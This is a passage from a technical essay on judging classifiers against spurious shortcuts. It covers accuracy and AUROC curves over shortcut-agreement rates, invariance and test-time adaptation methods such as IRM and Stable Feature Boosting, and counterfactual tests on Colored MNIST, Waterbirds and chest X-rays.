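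The same team tested gender as a shortcut for telling professions apart in short biographies. With the correlation reversed, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. The results varied widely, with IRM reaching only 47.1% for attorneys and paralegals and having a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs for DJs and paralegals. Readers can't work out a slope or a crossing point from scores on reversed data alone.

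Training data affect both ends of a line. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that more diverse training environments helped both ERM and IRM on Colored MNIST, with IRM gaining more in worst-group accuracy. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, using a growing share of examples with misleading correlations. Accuracy rose on kinds of misleading correlation absent from training but fell on ordinary examples. Such fine-tuning can raise one end of the line while lowering the other, and a table with only the difficult examples would omit the loss.

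### Is a flat line worth the lost accuracy?

The argument for flatness is strongest when nobody knows how the correlation will change. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its worst risk over all possible environments. In one example, the target Y is X₁ plus noise with variance 10, and the shortcut X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. A rule that uses only X₁ has an average squared error of 10. The best rule that uses both inputs has an error of 0.91, as long as the relation holds. If something fixes X₂ at one million, the error of the two-input rule exceeds 800 billion, while the error of the rule that uses only X₁ stays at 10.

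Makar and colleagues add a practical reason. If a model has the same risk at every agreement rate, a guarantee derived from one test distribution carries over to the others, so a developer doesn't need to predict q.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* argues, by contrast, that a predictor using only stable features is unlikely to be the best one in any particular environment. On Colored MNIST, a perfect shape reader scores 15 points lower than a model that uses colour at q = 0.9, and 15 points lower than a model that uses the reversed colour correlation at q = 0.1. No fixed model can achieve the higher score in both environments, but a model that adapts at test time might.

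Squared error has no upper limit, so a single bad environment can outweigh any number of good ones. Accuracy, however, is bounded. On Colored MNIST, ignoring colour lowers accuracy by at most 25 points, at q = 1, and raises it by at most 75, at q = 0. When gains and losses are limited like this, giving up accuracy to protect against a very unlikely reversal can be a bad tradeoff.

Some of the lost accuracy isn't a necessary price of flatness. Makar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best possible predictor on data without the correlation is one that ignores the shortcut. A well-trained flat model should therefore have at least as high a level as a sloping one. The difference between two models at any q splits into two parts:

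difference = (difference in level) + (difference in slope) · (q − 0.5)

For the reviews with actors' names, ERM's line is 12.6 points above IRM's at the average training rate of 0.925. About 10 of those points come from the slope, and any model that ignored the names would lose them. The other 2.4 come from the level, which suggests that the penalty also made the model worse at using the rest of the review text. On Colored MNIST, IRM's level is 17 points higher than ERM's, so its whole disadvantage at q = 0.9 comes from giving up colour. A gap in level like the one in the reviews is a reason to look for a better training method before accepting the trade-off.

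Average accuracy also doesn't show which groups get the wrong answers. At q = 0.9, model A is right on 91% of all examples but wrong on 45% of the conflicting ones, while model B is wrong on 26% of them. In the chest X-ray data, the conflicting examples are men with pneumonia and women without it. A hospital could reasonably prefer a model that misdiagnoses fewer of these patients, even if its average accuracy is lower.

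A developer who can check q after deployment has less need for a guarantee. If 70% of a sample of 200 labelled examples are aligned, the 95% interval for q is about 0.64 to 0.76. This interval lies entirely above the uncertainty range for the crossing point of models A and B, so model A is the more accurate choice until a later sample shows that q has fallen.

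## Curves that bend

A model's accuracy is linear in q as long as the model, the class proportions and the contents of each group stay fixed. If a curve bends by more than sampling error can explain, either one of these conditions has failed or the plotted metric is not an average over individual examples. This section covers the metric first because it is the easiest to check, then the test sets, and then the possibility that the model adapts to them.

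### AUROC is quadratic in q

AUROC, the chance that a random positive example outranks a random negative one (ties count as half), depends on the agreement rate through both members of the pair. If both classes have rate q, the positive is aligned with probability q, and so, independently, is the negative. That gives four kinds of pair:

AUROC(q) = q²·A(a,a) + q(1 − q)·[A(a,c) + A(c,a)] + (1 − q)²·A(c,c)

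Here A(a,c) is the chance that an aligned positive outranks a conflicting negative, and the other terms are defined the same way. Suppose A is 0.99 when both examples are aligned, 0.40 when both are conflicting, and 0.85 for each mixed pair.

| q | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Straight line between the ends | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.695 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

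The curve bulges because of the mixed pairs. If green points to the positive class, an aligned positive and a conflicting negative are both green, so colour can't separate them. The 0.85 therefore measures how well the model ranks by shape alone. A model that uses only colour scores 1 on pairs where both examples are aligned, 0 where both conflict, and 0.5 on mixed pairs, so its AUROC is exactly q. A model that uses only shape scores the same on all three kinds of pair, so its curve is flat. In this example, the bend comes from using both cues.

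Straight-line estimates are least accurate when extrapolating. A line through the values at q = 0.8 and 0.9 predicts 0.66 at q = 0.1, but the true value is 0.49, slightly worse than random ranking. A researcher who wants the AUROC curve should calculate the four pairwise values from the stored scores and use the formula. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) recommends a similar split into within-group and between-group parts, because a poor between-group part shows misranking that the within-group values don't.

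The mixed pairs also complicate comparisons between models. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a score that ranks perfectly within each of two groups but places every member of one group above every member of the other. Its AUROC is 1 − q(1 − q), which is 1 when q is 0 or 1 and falls to 0.75 when q is 0.5. A second score with a constant AUROC of 0.80 has a lower AUROC within both groups, but a higher overall AUROC when q is between about 0.28 and 0.72. So two models' AUROC curves can cross twice, and a fixed model's curve can be U-shaped.

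Such reversals also occur in real data. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 ways of scoring a language model's uncertainty on four question-answering tasks. In held-out data they found 66 comparisons in which one score did better than another on every task but worse on some mixture of the tasks. They don't claim that reversals are common. They also made 18 comparisons between scores for predicting an image classifier's errors on corrupted photographs. In 15 of these, one score did better in all four families of corruption, and in held-out data the same score also did better on every mixture of the families.

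### Other metrics

Any metric that averages a per-example score gives a straight line, including log loss and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probability). Makar and colleagues plotted AUROC, which is not such an average, in their bird experiment, so even fixed networks could have curves there. They report that log loss and the Brier score led to the same conclusions.

F1 can bend as q varies because it combines precision and recall in a ratio whose denominator changes with q. For example, a model might answer "positive" only when shape and colour both indicate a positive. On balanced data without label noise, it finds every aligned positive, misses every conflicting one and produces no false positives. Its accuracy is the straight line (1 + q)/2, while its F1 is the curve 2q/(1 + q). At q = 0.5, F1 is 0.67, whereas a straight line between the same endpoints would give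 0.5.

Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, can have a corner when plotted against q. A model that uses only colour and is always 85% confident has a calibration error of |q − 0.85|. The curve is a V that touches zero at q = 0.85, the average training rate, though the model is the same at every q.

### Test sets or model?

If the metric is an average and the curve still bends, the researcher can next plot accuracy against q separately for aligned and conflicting examples. For a fixed model and clean test sets, both lines are flat apart from sampling error. If either line drifts, the researcher can compare the model's outputs for an image that appears in two of the test sets. Identical outputs mean the model is fixed and the test sets differ in some other way, such as class proportions or image difficulty. Different outputs mean the model's answer depends on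 the other test inputs.

A plot can be straight even when the construction is flawed. Fixing P(label | shortcut) lets the class proportions change with q, but the share of each of the four groups is still linear in q. Accuracy is therefore also linear in q, though its slope may be misleading.

### Batch normalization

A model can adapt without its developers intending it. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each internal channel using a mean and a variance. Networks usually store these statistics during training and reuse them at test time. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposed calculating them from the test batch instead, to correct for changes in how the data looks.

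Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, point out that using a test batch's own statistics is already a form of adaptation, because each prediction then depends on the rest of the batch. Their main protocol forbids it. The choice of statistics strongly affected accuracy in their experiments, where networks learned a series of image domains and were then given a new one. Accuracy on the earlier domains averaged 39% when adapted networks used the new domain's statistics for every image, and 65% when each batch held a single domain and supplied its own statistics.

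On balanced Colored MNIST, half the images are red at every q, so the average colour of a batch barely changes with q and the early layers have little to respond to. When the classes are unequal, the mix of colours changes with q, so the batch statistics change too.

The correction can also go in the wrong direction. In *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) analyse a classifier with a single input. The two classes form bell curves around −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the best threshold is zero when the classes are equally common. If 70% of the test examples are positive, their mean is 0.8, and a method that recentres on the mean moves the threshold up to 0.8. The threshold should instead move down, because positives are now more common. Recentring raises the error rate from 2.3% to about 8%.

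A researcher can check whether batch normalization explains a bend by rerunning the sweep with the stored training statistics. If the published result uses test-batch statistics, the caption should give the batch size and state whether each batch contained a single agreement rate. Shuffling the test sets together gives every q similar statistics and can hide the effect.

### What unlabelled data can reveal

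Other models are designed to adapt. They can learn whether the shortcut correlates positively or negatively with the label without seeing any test labels, provided they have a second cue that is reliable.

On Colored MNIST, shape gives the right label 75% of the time and colour gives it with probability q. The two cues give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of images on which they agree is

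0.75·q + 0.25·(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5·q

The two cues agree on 70% of images at q = 0.9 and 30% at q = 0.1. A model that detects both cues can therefore estimate q from how often they agree. For q near 0.9, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.04 with 512 images and 0.11 with 64.

The method fails if shape is not trustworthy. Suppose shape were right only 25% of the time and colour 10%. The images would look exactly as they do when shape is right 75% of the time and colour 90%, but every label would be reversed. Jhawar and Wang prove that if two equally likely situations produce the same unlabelled evidence but call for different actions, any method that relies on that evidence picks the wrong action at least half the time. Adaptation therefore requires an assumption about what stays stable, and more unlabelled data can't replace that assumption.

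### The best achievable curve

A model that knows q can choose the best rule for each test set. Below q = 0.5 it should read colour in reverse, which makes colour right with probability 1 − q. If shape and colour, read in this way, point to different labels, the model should follow the more reliable cue. Above q = 0.75 that is colour, and accuracy is q. Below q = 0.25 it is reversed colour, and accuracy is 1 − q. In between, shape is more reliable and accuracy is 75%. The best achievable accuracy is therefore

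max(q, 1 − q, 0.75)

The curve falls from 100% at q = 0 to 75% at q = 0.25, stays flat until q = 0.75, and rises back to 100% at q = 1. Each of its three pieces lies on the straight line of a fixed model, and the adaptive model switches between these fixed models.

### Stable Feature Boosting

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* introduces a method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), that comes close to this curve without test labels. During training it learns two sets of features. A penalty such as IRM's keeps the first set stable across environments, and a second penalty discourages any overlap between the two sets beyond what the label explains. On Colored MNIST the stable set should capture shape and the other colour. In a new test environment, the method then does the following:

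1. It uses the stable predictor's probabilities as provisional labels, called pseudo-labels.
2. It fits a classifier that predicts these pseudo-labels from the unstable features.
3. It corrects that classifier for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
4. It combines the corrected prediction with the stable one.

The correction matters because mistakes in the pseudo-labels make colour look less informative than it is. Let p̂ be the probability that an image with a given colour has pseudo-label 1, and let ε₀ and ε₁ be the pseudo-labels' accuracies on the two classes. The corrected probability is

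p = (p̂ + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

If q = 0.1 and green was associated with class 1 in training, only 10% of the green test images belong to class 1. A perfect shape reader gives probabilities of 75% or 25%, and a pseudo-label drawn from them is right with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The average pseudo-label among green images is therefore 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.40. The correction gives (0.40 − 0.375) / 0.25 = 0.10, which is the true value.

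With balanced classes, the last step multiplies the odds from the two cues. A green image whose shape suggests class 1 has odds of 3 to 1 from shape and 1 to 9 from colour, so the combined odds are 1 to 3 and the prediction is class 0. Without the correction, the odds from colour would be only 2 to 3, making the combined odds 2 to 1 in favour of class 1. The prediction would then always match the shape cue, and adaptation would gain nothing.

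The proof that SFB works needs three assumptions. The relation between the stable features and the label must be the same in training and test, which a change in class proportions would usually break. The stable and unstable features must be independent given the label. The stable features must also predict the label better than chance in the test environment. In addition, the stable predictor has to be well calibrated, because SFB uses that predictor's confidence to estimate the accuracies of the pseudo-labels. SFB may not need the independence assumption, since it still scored 88.6% on a synthetic dataset that violates it, compared with 69.6% for IRM.

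In the paper's main Colored MNIST comparison at q = 0.1, SFB scored 88.1%, the same model before adaptation 70.6%, IRM 69.7% and ERM 27.9%. A network trained on labelled data from the test environment reached 89.9%. In a separate test of the components, one round of adaptation without correction or calibration scored 78.0%. Adding the correction raised this to 83.4%, also calibrating the stable predictor raised it to 84.9%, and repeating the pseudo-labelling five times raised it to 88.7%.

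The appendix has a full sweep, with the reversed half of the axis marked from −0.6 to −1.0. ERM's scores show that these values mean q = 0.4 to 0. In this sweep, "self-trained" means that all of a model's layers were updated using its own predictions as labels.

| q | Best achievable | ERM | ERM, self-trained | IRM | IRM, self-trained | SFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 70.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
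| 0.9 | 90% | 88.5% | 90.0% | 70.3% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 68.7% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 52.5% | 50.1% | 69.9% | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 34.7% | 30.1% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 16.4% | 9.9% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 88.7% |
| 0 | 100% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 98.2% | 98.9% |

ERM and IRM are fixed, and their scores lie almost exactly on straight lines. Self-training always changed ERM in the same direction, making it rely only on colour, so its curve stayed straight. Self-training IRM produced a bend because its initial predictions came mostly from shape, but its accuracy at q = 0.5 was six points lower than plain IRM's. SFB avoided most of that loss.

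### High at both ends

SFB's accuracy is near 100% at both q = 0 and q = 1, and only about one point higher at q = 1. A model that ignores colour has an expected accuracy of at most 75% at any agreement rate, so these scores show that SFB uses colour heavily and with the correct relationship to the label at each end. For a fixed model, though, the same small slope would suggest little dependence on colour.

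Group accuracies show this. A model on the best achievable curve follows colour at q = 0.9, so it gets every aligned example right and every conflicting one wrong. At q = 0.1 it does the reverse. SFB's 88.7% accuracy at q = 0.1 implies something similar. If it uses reversed colour on some images and shape on the rest, it gets only about 6% of the aligned examples right. The curve looks robust, but in each environment the gain in overall accuracy comes with low accuracy on the minority group.

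Whether that is acceptable depends on the shortcut. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) applied a related method to chest X-rays in *Beyond Invariance*, with fluid around the lungs as the label and the patient's sex as the shortcut. They argue that sex can carry useful information about how common a disease is in a given population, but acknowledge that some applications restrict or forbid its use.

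Their model predicts the label and the shortcut together, so it needs shortcut labels in training. In the test environment, the method estimates the share of each of the four groups. It assigns every image a probability for each group, averages these to get new shares, and repeats. The model then adjusts its predictions to the estimated shares. Unlike SFB, this method allows for changes in class proportions, but it assumes that images within each group look the same as in training.

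Sun and colleagues trained at q = 0.95 and tested on 21 agreement rates from 0 to 1, for both Colored MNIST and the X-rays. ERM got steadily worse as q fell, while models trained to ignore the shortcut had roughly flat curves. The adapted models had U-shaped curves that touched the flat line at q = 0.5, where the shortcut is uninformative. The vertical axis is AUROC, so the shape alone wouldn't prove adaptation. The comparison with the same model's flat curve before adaptation is better evidence.

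### Adaptation that makes the shortcut worse

Some popular methods update the model to make its predictions on test data more confident. The best known, Tent, minimizes entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes. If the confident predictions come from the shortcut, this update makes the model rely on the shortcut more. A more recent method, DeYO, cuts each image into patches, shuffles them and checks whether the prediction changes. If the prediction barely changes, it probably didn't rely on shape, so DeYO leaves that image out of the update.

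In *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add a check on whether the prediction stays the same under small changes in style. Their method, DualTTA, raises confidence on images that pass both checks and lowers it on images that fail both.

| Adaptation | Colored MNIST, average | Colored MNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
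| None | 63.5% | 20.1% | 81.8% | 62.9% |
| Tent | 56.5% | 9.0% | 83.6% | 55.0% |
| DeYO | 78.0% | 65.6% | 87.2% | 72.0% |
| DualTTA | 82.1% | 68.8% | 88.4% | 72.5% |

On Waterbirds, Tent raised average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy by eight points, so the average alone would have made Tent look helpful. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) describes a Colored MNIST setup with q = 0.8 in training and 0.1 in the test. Nguyen and colleagues average accuracy over the groups, and that average couldn't exceed 75% if a quarter of the labels were flipped. Their version probably has less label noise, so their figures aren't comparable with SFB's.

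Judging by the worst-group scores, DualTTA seems to have moved the model towards using shape rather than using colour in reverse. The model gets at least 68.8% right in every group, whereas one that had learned to use colour in reverse would fail on nearly all aligned examples. DualTTA's curve should be closer to a flat line than to a U, though only a sweep could confirm that.

Adaptation adds another source of variation. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO on blurred photographs with five random seeds, one image at a time. The final entropy was almost identical in every run, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Entropy, which the method minimizes, therefore doesn't show which runs are more accurate. Jhawar and Wang also found cases in which reordering the same test images changed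 which adaptation method worked best. A sweep of an adaptive model should restart adaptation from the original weights at each q and repeat it with several seeds and image orders.

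## What a flat or sloping curve does not prove

A fixed model's line is flat when the model is equally accurate on aligned and conflicting examples. This does not prove that the model ignores the shortcut, because it may gain as many right answers from the shortcut as it loses. The line can also slope when the model ignores the shortcut, because one group of examples may be harder than the other.

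### Four properties, from strong to weak

The claim that a classifier "doesn't depend on" a shortcut could mean any of these:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual invariance | Changing only the shortcut in an input never changes the output |
| Invariant joint distribution | Each combination of output and label is equally common at every q |
| Risk invariance | The average loss is the same on every permitted test distribution |
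| Flat accuracy | Accuracy is the same at every q |

"Output" here means the model's score, such as 80% confidence in class 1, and not only the class it picks.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced the strongest of these properties, counterfactual invariance. For each input, a counterfactually invariant model gives the same output as it would if only the shortcut had been different. For example, it gives the same output for a handwritten 3 in red as for the same 3 in green.

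Each property implies the one below it under two assumptions. The label and the shortcut together produce the input, as they do when an experimenter paints a digit, and the test distributions differ only in how common each shortcut value is within each class. The argument has three steps:

1. Within a class, aligned and conflicting inputs differ only in the shortcut. A counterfactually invariant model gives both groups the same mix of outputs, so changing q can't change how often an output occurs together with a label.
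2. The loss on an example depends only on the output and the label. If every combination of the two stays equally common, the average loss stays the same.
3. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate, so equal risk means equal accuracy.

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, prove the second step by writing the risk as a weighted average over the four groups defined by label and shortcut. If the outputs in a class have the same distribution for both shortcut values, the two groups in that class have equal risk, and shifting weight between them does not change the overall risk.

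The third step fails for other kinds of loss. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 60% on every aligned example, 90% on four-fifths of the conflicting examples, and 12% on the rest. Its average logarithmic loss is about 0.51 in both groups, but its accuracy is 100% on aligned examples and 80% on conflicting ones. Its outputs also differ between the groups, so equal risk doesn't require an invariant joint distribution.

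### When the input produces the label

The assumption about causes matters because Veitch and colleagues show that the consequences of counterfactual invariance depend on it. If the label causes the input, a counterfactually invariant model's output must be independent of the shortcut within each class. If the input causes the label, and nobody selected the data by label and shortcut, the output must be independent of the shortcut overall but can depend on it within a class.

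Makar and D'Amour's example of an input that produces the label is predicting heart disease from a patient's risk factors. Suppose a model predicts disease whenever blood pressure is high, and half the patients at each of two clinics have high blood pressure. Because of differences in diet, disease is more common at clinic A:

| Share of patients with disease | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
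| High blood pressure | 90% | 60% |
| Normal blood pressure | 40% | 10% |

The clinic's name is a shortcut, where A is associated with disease and B with health. The model never uses the name, yet it is right for 69% of the aligned patients and 86% of the conflicting ones. At clinic A, diet makes many patients ill despite normal blood pressure. These patients count as aligned, and the model misses them, so its accuracy curve slopes downward as the share of aligned patients rises.

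### Flat lines from models that respond to the shortcut

A model that always answers "class 1" has all four properties, and its accuracy curve is flat at 50%, so even perfect invariance does not show whether a model can do the task.

A more deceptive case needs a version of Colored MNIST without label noise. Suppose half the digits have thick strokes, and thickness is unrelated to label and colour. The model leans towards the label that colour suggests on thick digits and away from it on thin ones:

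| | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Thick digits | 95% | 55% |
| Thin digits | 55% | 95% |
| All digits | 75% | 75% |

The line is flat at 75%, as it is for a perfect shape reader on the original dataset. If the figures are the same in both classes, the frequency of each combination of predicted class and label also stays the same at every q. But recolouring the digits lowers accuracy from 95% to 55% on the thick ones and raises it from 55% to 95% on the thin ones, so at least 40% of the predictions in each group must change.

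An even more extreme model would always follow colour on thick digits and always oppose it on thin ones. It would score 50% at every q, and recolouring would change all of its predictions. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that no set of independence conditions puts any limit on how often the output changes with the attribute. No amount of data from a sweep can provide such a limit, because a sweep measures how outputs, labels and shortcuts occur together and never shows the same input with the attribute changed.

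Flat accuracy is even weaker evidence that color doesn't affect a model. Suppose a model gets 90% of green digits right and 60% of red ones, in both classes, because green ink is easier to read. With balanced classes, half the digits are green at every q, so its accuracy is always 75%. But if the two classes can have different agreement rates, a test set could be entirely green, where the model's accuracy is 90%, or entirely red, where it is 60%.

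### When the level helps

The label noise in the original Colored MNIST makes a high, flat line much better evidence. At q = 0.5, following the shape is right 75% of the time and going against it only 25%. A model therefore loses half a point of accuracy for every 1% of images on which it departs from the shape. Recolouring changes a prediction only if the model departs from the shape in exactly one of the two colours. This gives

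|slope| ≤ share of predictions that recolouring changes ≤ 4 · (75% − level)

The levels and slopes from *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* give these limits:

| Model | Predictions changed, at least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90% | 90% |
| IRM | 6% | 23% |
| V-REx | 4% | 20% |
| meta-IRM | 1% | 17% |

For ERM the lower and upper limits are equal, so the line alone shows how often recolouring changes the answer. Meta-IRM's line is almost flat, but recolouring could still change about one prediction in six. The upper limit also counts ordinary mistakes in reading digits, so it is 9% even for the grayscale model, which can't respond to colour. On most real tasks the highest achievable accuracy is unknown, so the accuracy level doesn't give an upper limit.

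### Slopes that come from difficulty

Aligned examples can be harder than conflicting ones for reasons unrelated to the correlation in training. For example, waterbirds might be difficult to see against water and landbirds against woodland. A model that uses only the bird might then score 80% on matching backgrounds and 92% on the others, a slope of −12 points. A flat line on these images would be a reason to suspect that the model uses the background, since that cue could make up for the 12 points lost to camouflage.

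A shortcut-blind reference can reveal such differences in difficulty, but the right reference depends on the suspected problem. If the aligned photographs show more distant birds, a model trained on birds cut out of their backgrounds will have the same difficulty. Cutting out the birds also removes the camouflage, so to include that effect, the reference should be a model trained on full images at q = 0.5, which still has to find the bird against its background.

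A model confused by camouflage isn't strictly counterfactually invariant, since a new background can change its answer. Sometimes a good model shouldn't be invariant. Makar and D'Amour point out that heart conditions look very different in children's and adults' electrocardiograms, so a model that ignores age may read both badly.

### A flat line with a sloping loss

Accuracy depends only on which class a model picks, so it can stay flat while the model's confidence depends on the shortcut. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* includes an example in its two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The label is +1 or −1. The shape bit matches the label 90% of the time, and the colour bit matches it with probability q. The model outputs a number whose sign is the predicted class, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and the label. Training uses q = 0.8 and q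 = 0.75.

The table gives each predictor's output in the direction of the class that the shape suggests.

| Method | Output if colour agrees with shape | Output if it disagrees | Loss at q = 0.8 | Loss at q = 0.75 | Loss at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full version | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical version | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

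All the outputs are positive, so every predictor picks the class the shape suggests and is right 90% of the time at every q. The plot would show three identical flat lines, even though the practical version of IRM depends on colour even more than ERM does.

The cause is the practical penalty, which checks only whether multiplying all outputs by a common factor would lower the loss. With squared loss, no factor lowers it if the average of the squared output equals the average of output times label. The practical version's predictor meets this condition at every agreement rate (both averages are 0.70 at q = 0.8, for example, and 0.24 at q = 0.1), so its penalty is zero, as is the shape-only predictor's. Its two training losses sum to 0.32, against 0.36 for the shape-only predictor, so the practical objective is lower for it. Adding more training environments doesn't help as long as colour agrees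 with the label more than 72% of the time in all of them.

With squared loss, this failure occurs only if fewer than about 15% of the labels are flipped, so it does not occur on the original dataset, where 25% are flipped. When the researchers trained networks on images with 10% label noise, IRM lost the advantage it had on the original task, and its test loss was similar to ERM's. The calculation had predicted a worse result for IRM.

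The full version of IRM doesn't guarantee equal risk either. It requires a cue to have the same meaning in every environment, but the cue can be missing more often in some of them. The paper constructs a case with two such cues, in which IRM picks the one missing less often in training and does worse when that cue becomes rarer. Requiring an invariant joint distribution would prevent this, but no useful predictor can satisfy that requirement if the class proportions change.

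### Other shortcuts

A sweep over one shortcut does not test whether the model relies on others. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) raises this objection to the usual evaluation of shortcut removal, which checks whether a model avoids known shortcuts but not whether it uses features relevant to the task. The survey adds that removing one shortcut can lead a model to exploit others.

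*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) named this problem after the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains it with a simple linear model. Each cue has a strength, and the model is right if the cues pointing to the correct label are stronger in total than the cues pointing away from it. Suppose the bird has strength 2, the background 4 and a watermark 3. If only the background points to the wrong label, the model is right, because 2 + 3 is more than 4. Training the model to ignore the watermark makes it wrong on the same image, because 2 is less than 4.

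In this example, accuracy drops further because the watermark no longer compensates for the misleading background, while the model's reliance on the background hasn't grown. A larger drop in accuracy where the background misleads is therefore not enough to show that the model depends on the background more.

Alavi tested the explanation on a version of Waterbirds in which some images also have a watermark. In training, the background agreed with the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. Randomizing one of them in the training images had these effects:

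| Training | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background randomized | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark randomized | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both randomized | – | – | 98.2% |

ERM does worst on the group where both the background and the watermark mislead. A sweep that varied only the background and kept every watermark aligned would never reach that group, and ERM's accuracy would end at 91.9%. After training with randomized watermarks, the same sweep would end at 86.2%, which looks worse even though worst-group accuracy rose by 19 points.

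The remedy is to test combinations of shortcuts. Two binary shortcuts give four combinations within each class, and eight give 256, so researchers soon need images they can generate or edit. In one experiment, Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts, such as coloured borders and tints, to pictures of cats and dogs and randomized four of them in training. Accuracy fell by an average of 42 percentage points in the groups where only the other four were misleading.

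The training environment can supply a shortcut. In the variant of Colored MNIST by Guo and colleagues, class 1 makes up 90% of one training environment and 10% of the other, and a third colour helps show which environment an image comes from. A network can recognize the environment from the colours and guess its more common class. IRM's penalty does little to prevent this, because it works by comparing inputs that have the same internal representation in both environments. IRM's accuracy dropped sharply once the parameter controlling the colour correlations exceeded 0.75, the reliability of shape. Balancing the classes did not solve the problem.

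The sweep also covers only the shortcut values in its test sets. A flat line for red and green digits gives no information about blue ones.

### Subgroups, edits and flip rates

The easiest follow-up is to split the four groups further by anything that might change how the model uses the shortcut, such as stroke thickness or image quality. For the model that treats thick and thin digits differently, this replaces one flat line with two lines that have slopes of +40 and −40 points. This works only if someone thinks of the right split, and each split leaves fewer conflicting examples per subgroup.

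A researcher can avoid this guesswork by changing only the shortcut in each test example and comparing the model's predictions on the two versions. In a binary task, the slope for these pairs is h − g, where h is the share of pairs in which the model is right only on the aligned version and g is the share in which it is right only on the conflicting version. The flip rate, the share of predictions that the edit changes, is h + g. If h and g are both 20%, the slope is zero but the flip rate is 40%. The flip rate can be computed without labels because it only compares two predictions. It still needs a margin of error, even if no prediction changes.

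A low flip rate doesn't prove that a model ignores a shortcut, because changing the shortcut may shift the model's confidence too little to change the predicted class. In the two-bit example, recolouring never changes a prediction. The flip rate can also be low because a model uses several shortcuts. With Alavi's eight shortcuts, changing any one of them rarely changed the prediction because the other seven still favoured the original class. A test based on flips found no shortcuts in three of five training runs, whereas a test based on the change in the model's score found all eight.

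Researchers should therefore report the change in the score along with the flip rate. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, propose a measure that includes confidence. It is zero if the predicted class changes, and otherwise the square root of the product of the two confidences. This suits their purpose, which is to compare image classifiers, but it penalizes low confidence as well as sensitivity. A model that relies only on shape and is always 75% confident would get only 0.75 on this measure, even though recolouring has no effect on it. The difference between the model's scores before and after recolouring avoids this problem.

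In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) combine an edit with a shortcut-blind reference. Their models use 59 features of a mathematical function to predict which of two optimization algorithms will do better on it. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values without reordering them changes 23 of the features but not the algorithms' results.

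A model with all the features had an R² of 0.85 before the edit and 0.23 afterwards, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A reference model restricted to the 36 unaffected features stayed at 0.45. The full model also had those 36 features, so its drop must come from reliance on the other 23. When the researchers also resampled the set of functions, the drop remained clear, but it became uncertain whether the full model did worse than the reference.

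### How much error the shortcut adds

Tanaka and colleagues also derive a formula for the cost of this reliance. Let h be the model's output, y the correct value, and h̄ the model's average output over the shortcut values for inputs with the same core features. Then

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

where E is the average over the data on which the model will run. The last term measures how much the output varies with the shortcut, and it is the error that averaging out the shortcut would remove.

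The formula holds only if the shortcut gives no further information about y once the core features are known. Colour in the two-bit example meets this condition at q = 0.5, where the squared errors (without the factor of one half in the loss) are as follows:

| Method | Total error | Error of the averaged output | Added by colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| IRM, full version | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
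| IRM, practical version | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The last column distinguishes three models that are indistinguishable by accuracy. It is also easy to estimate from edits, without labels. If both colours are equally common for every shape, each pair of original and edited inputs contributes the square of half the difference between the model's two outputs.

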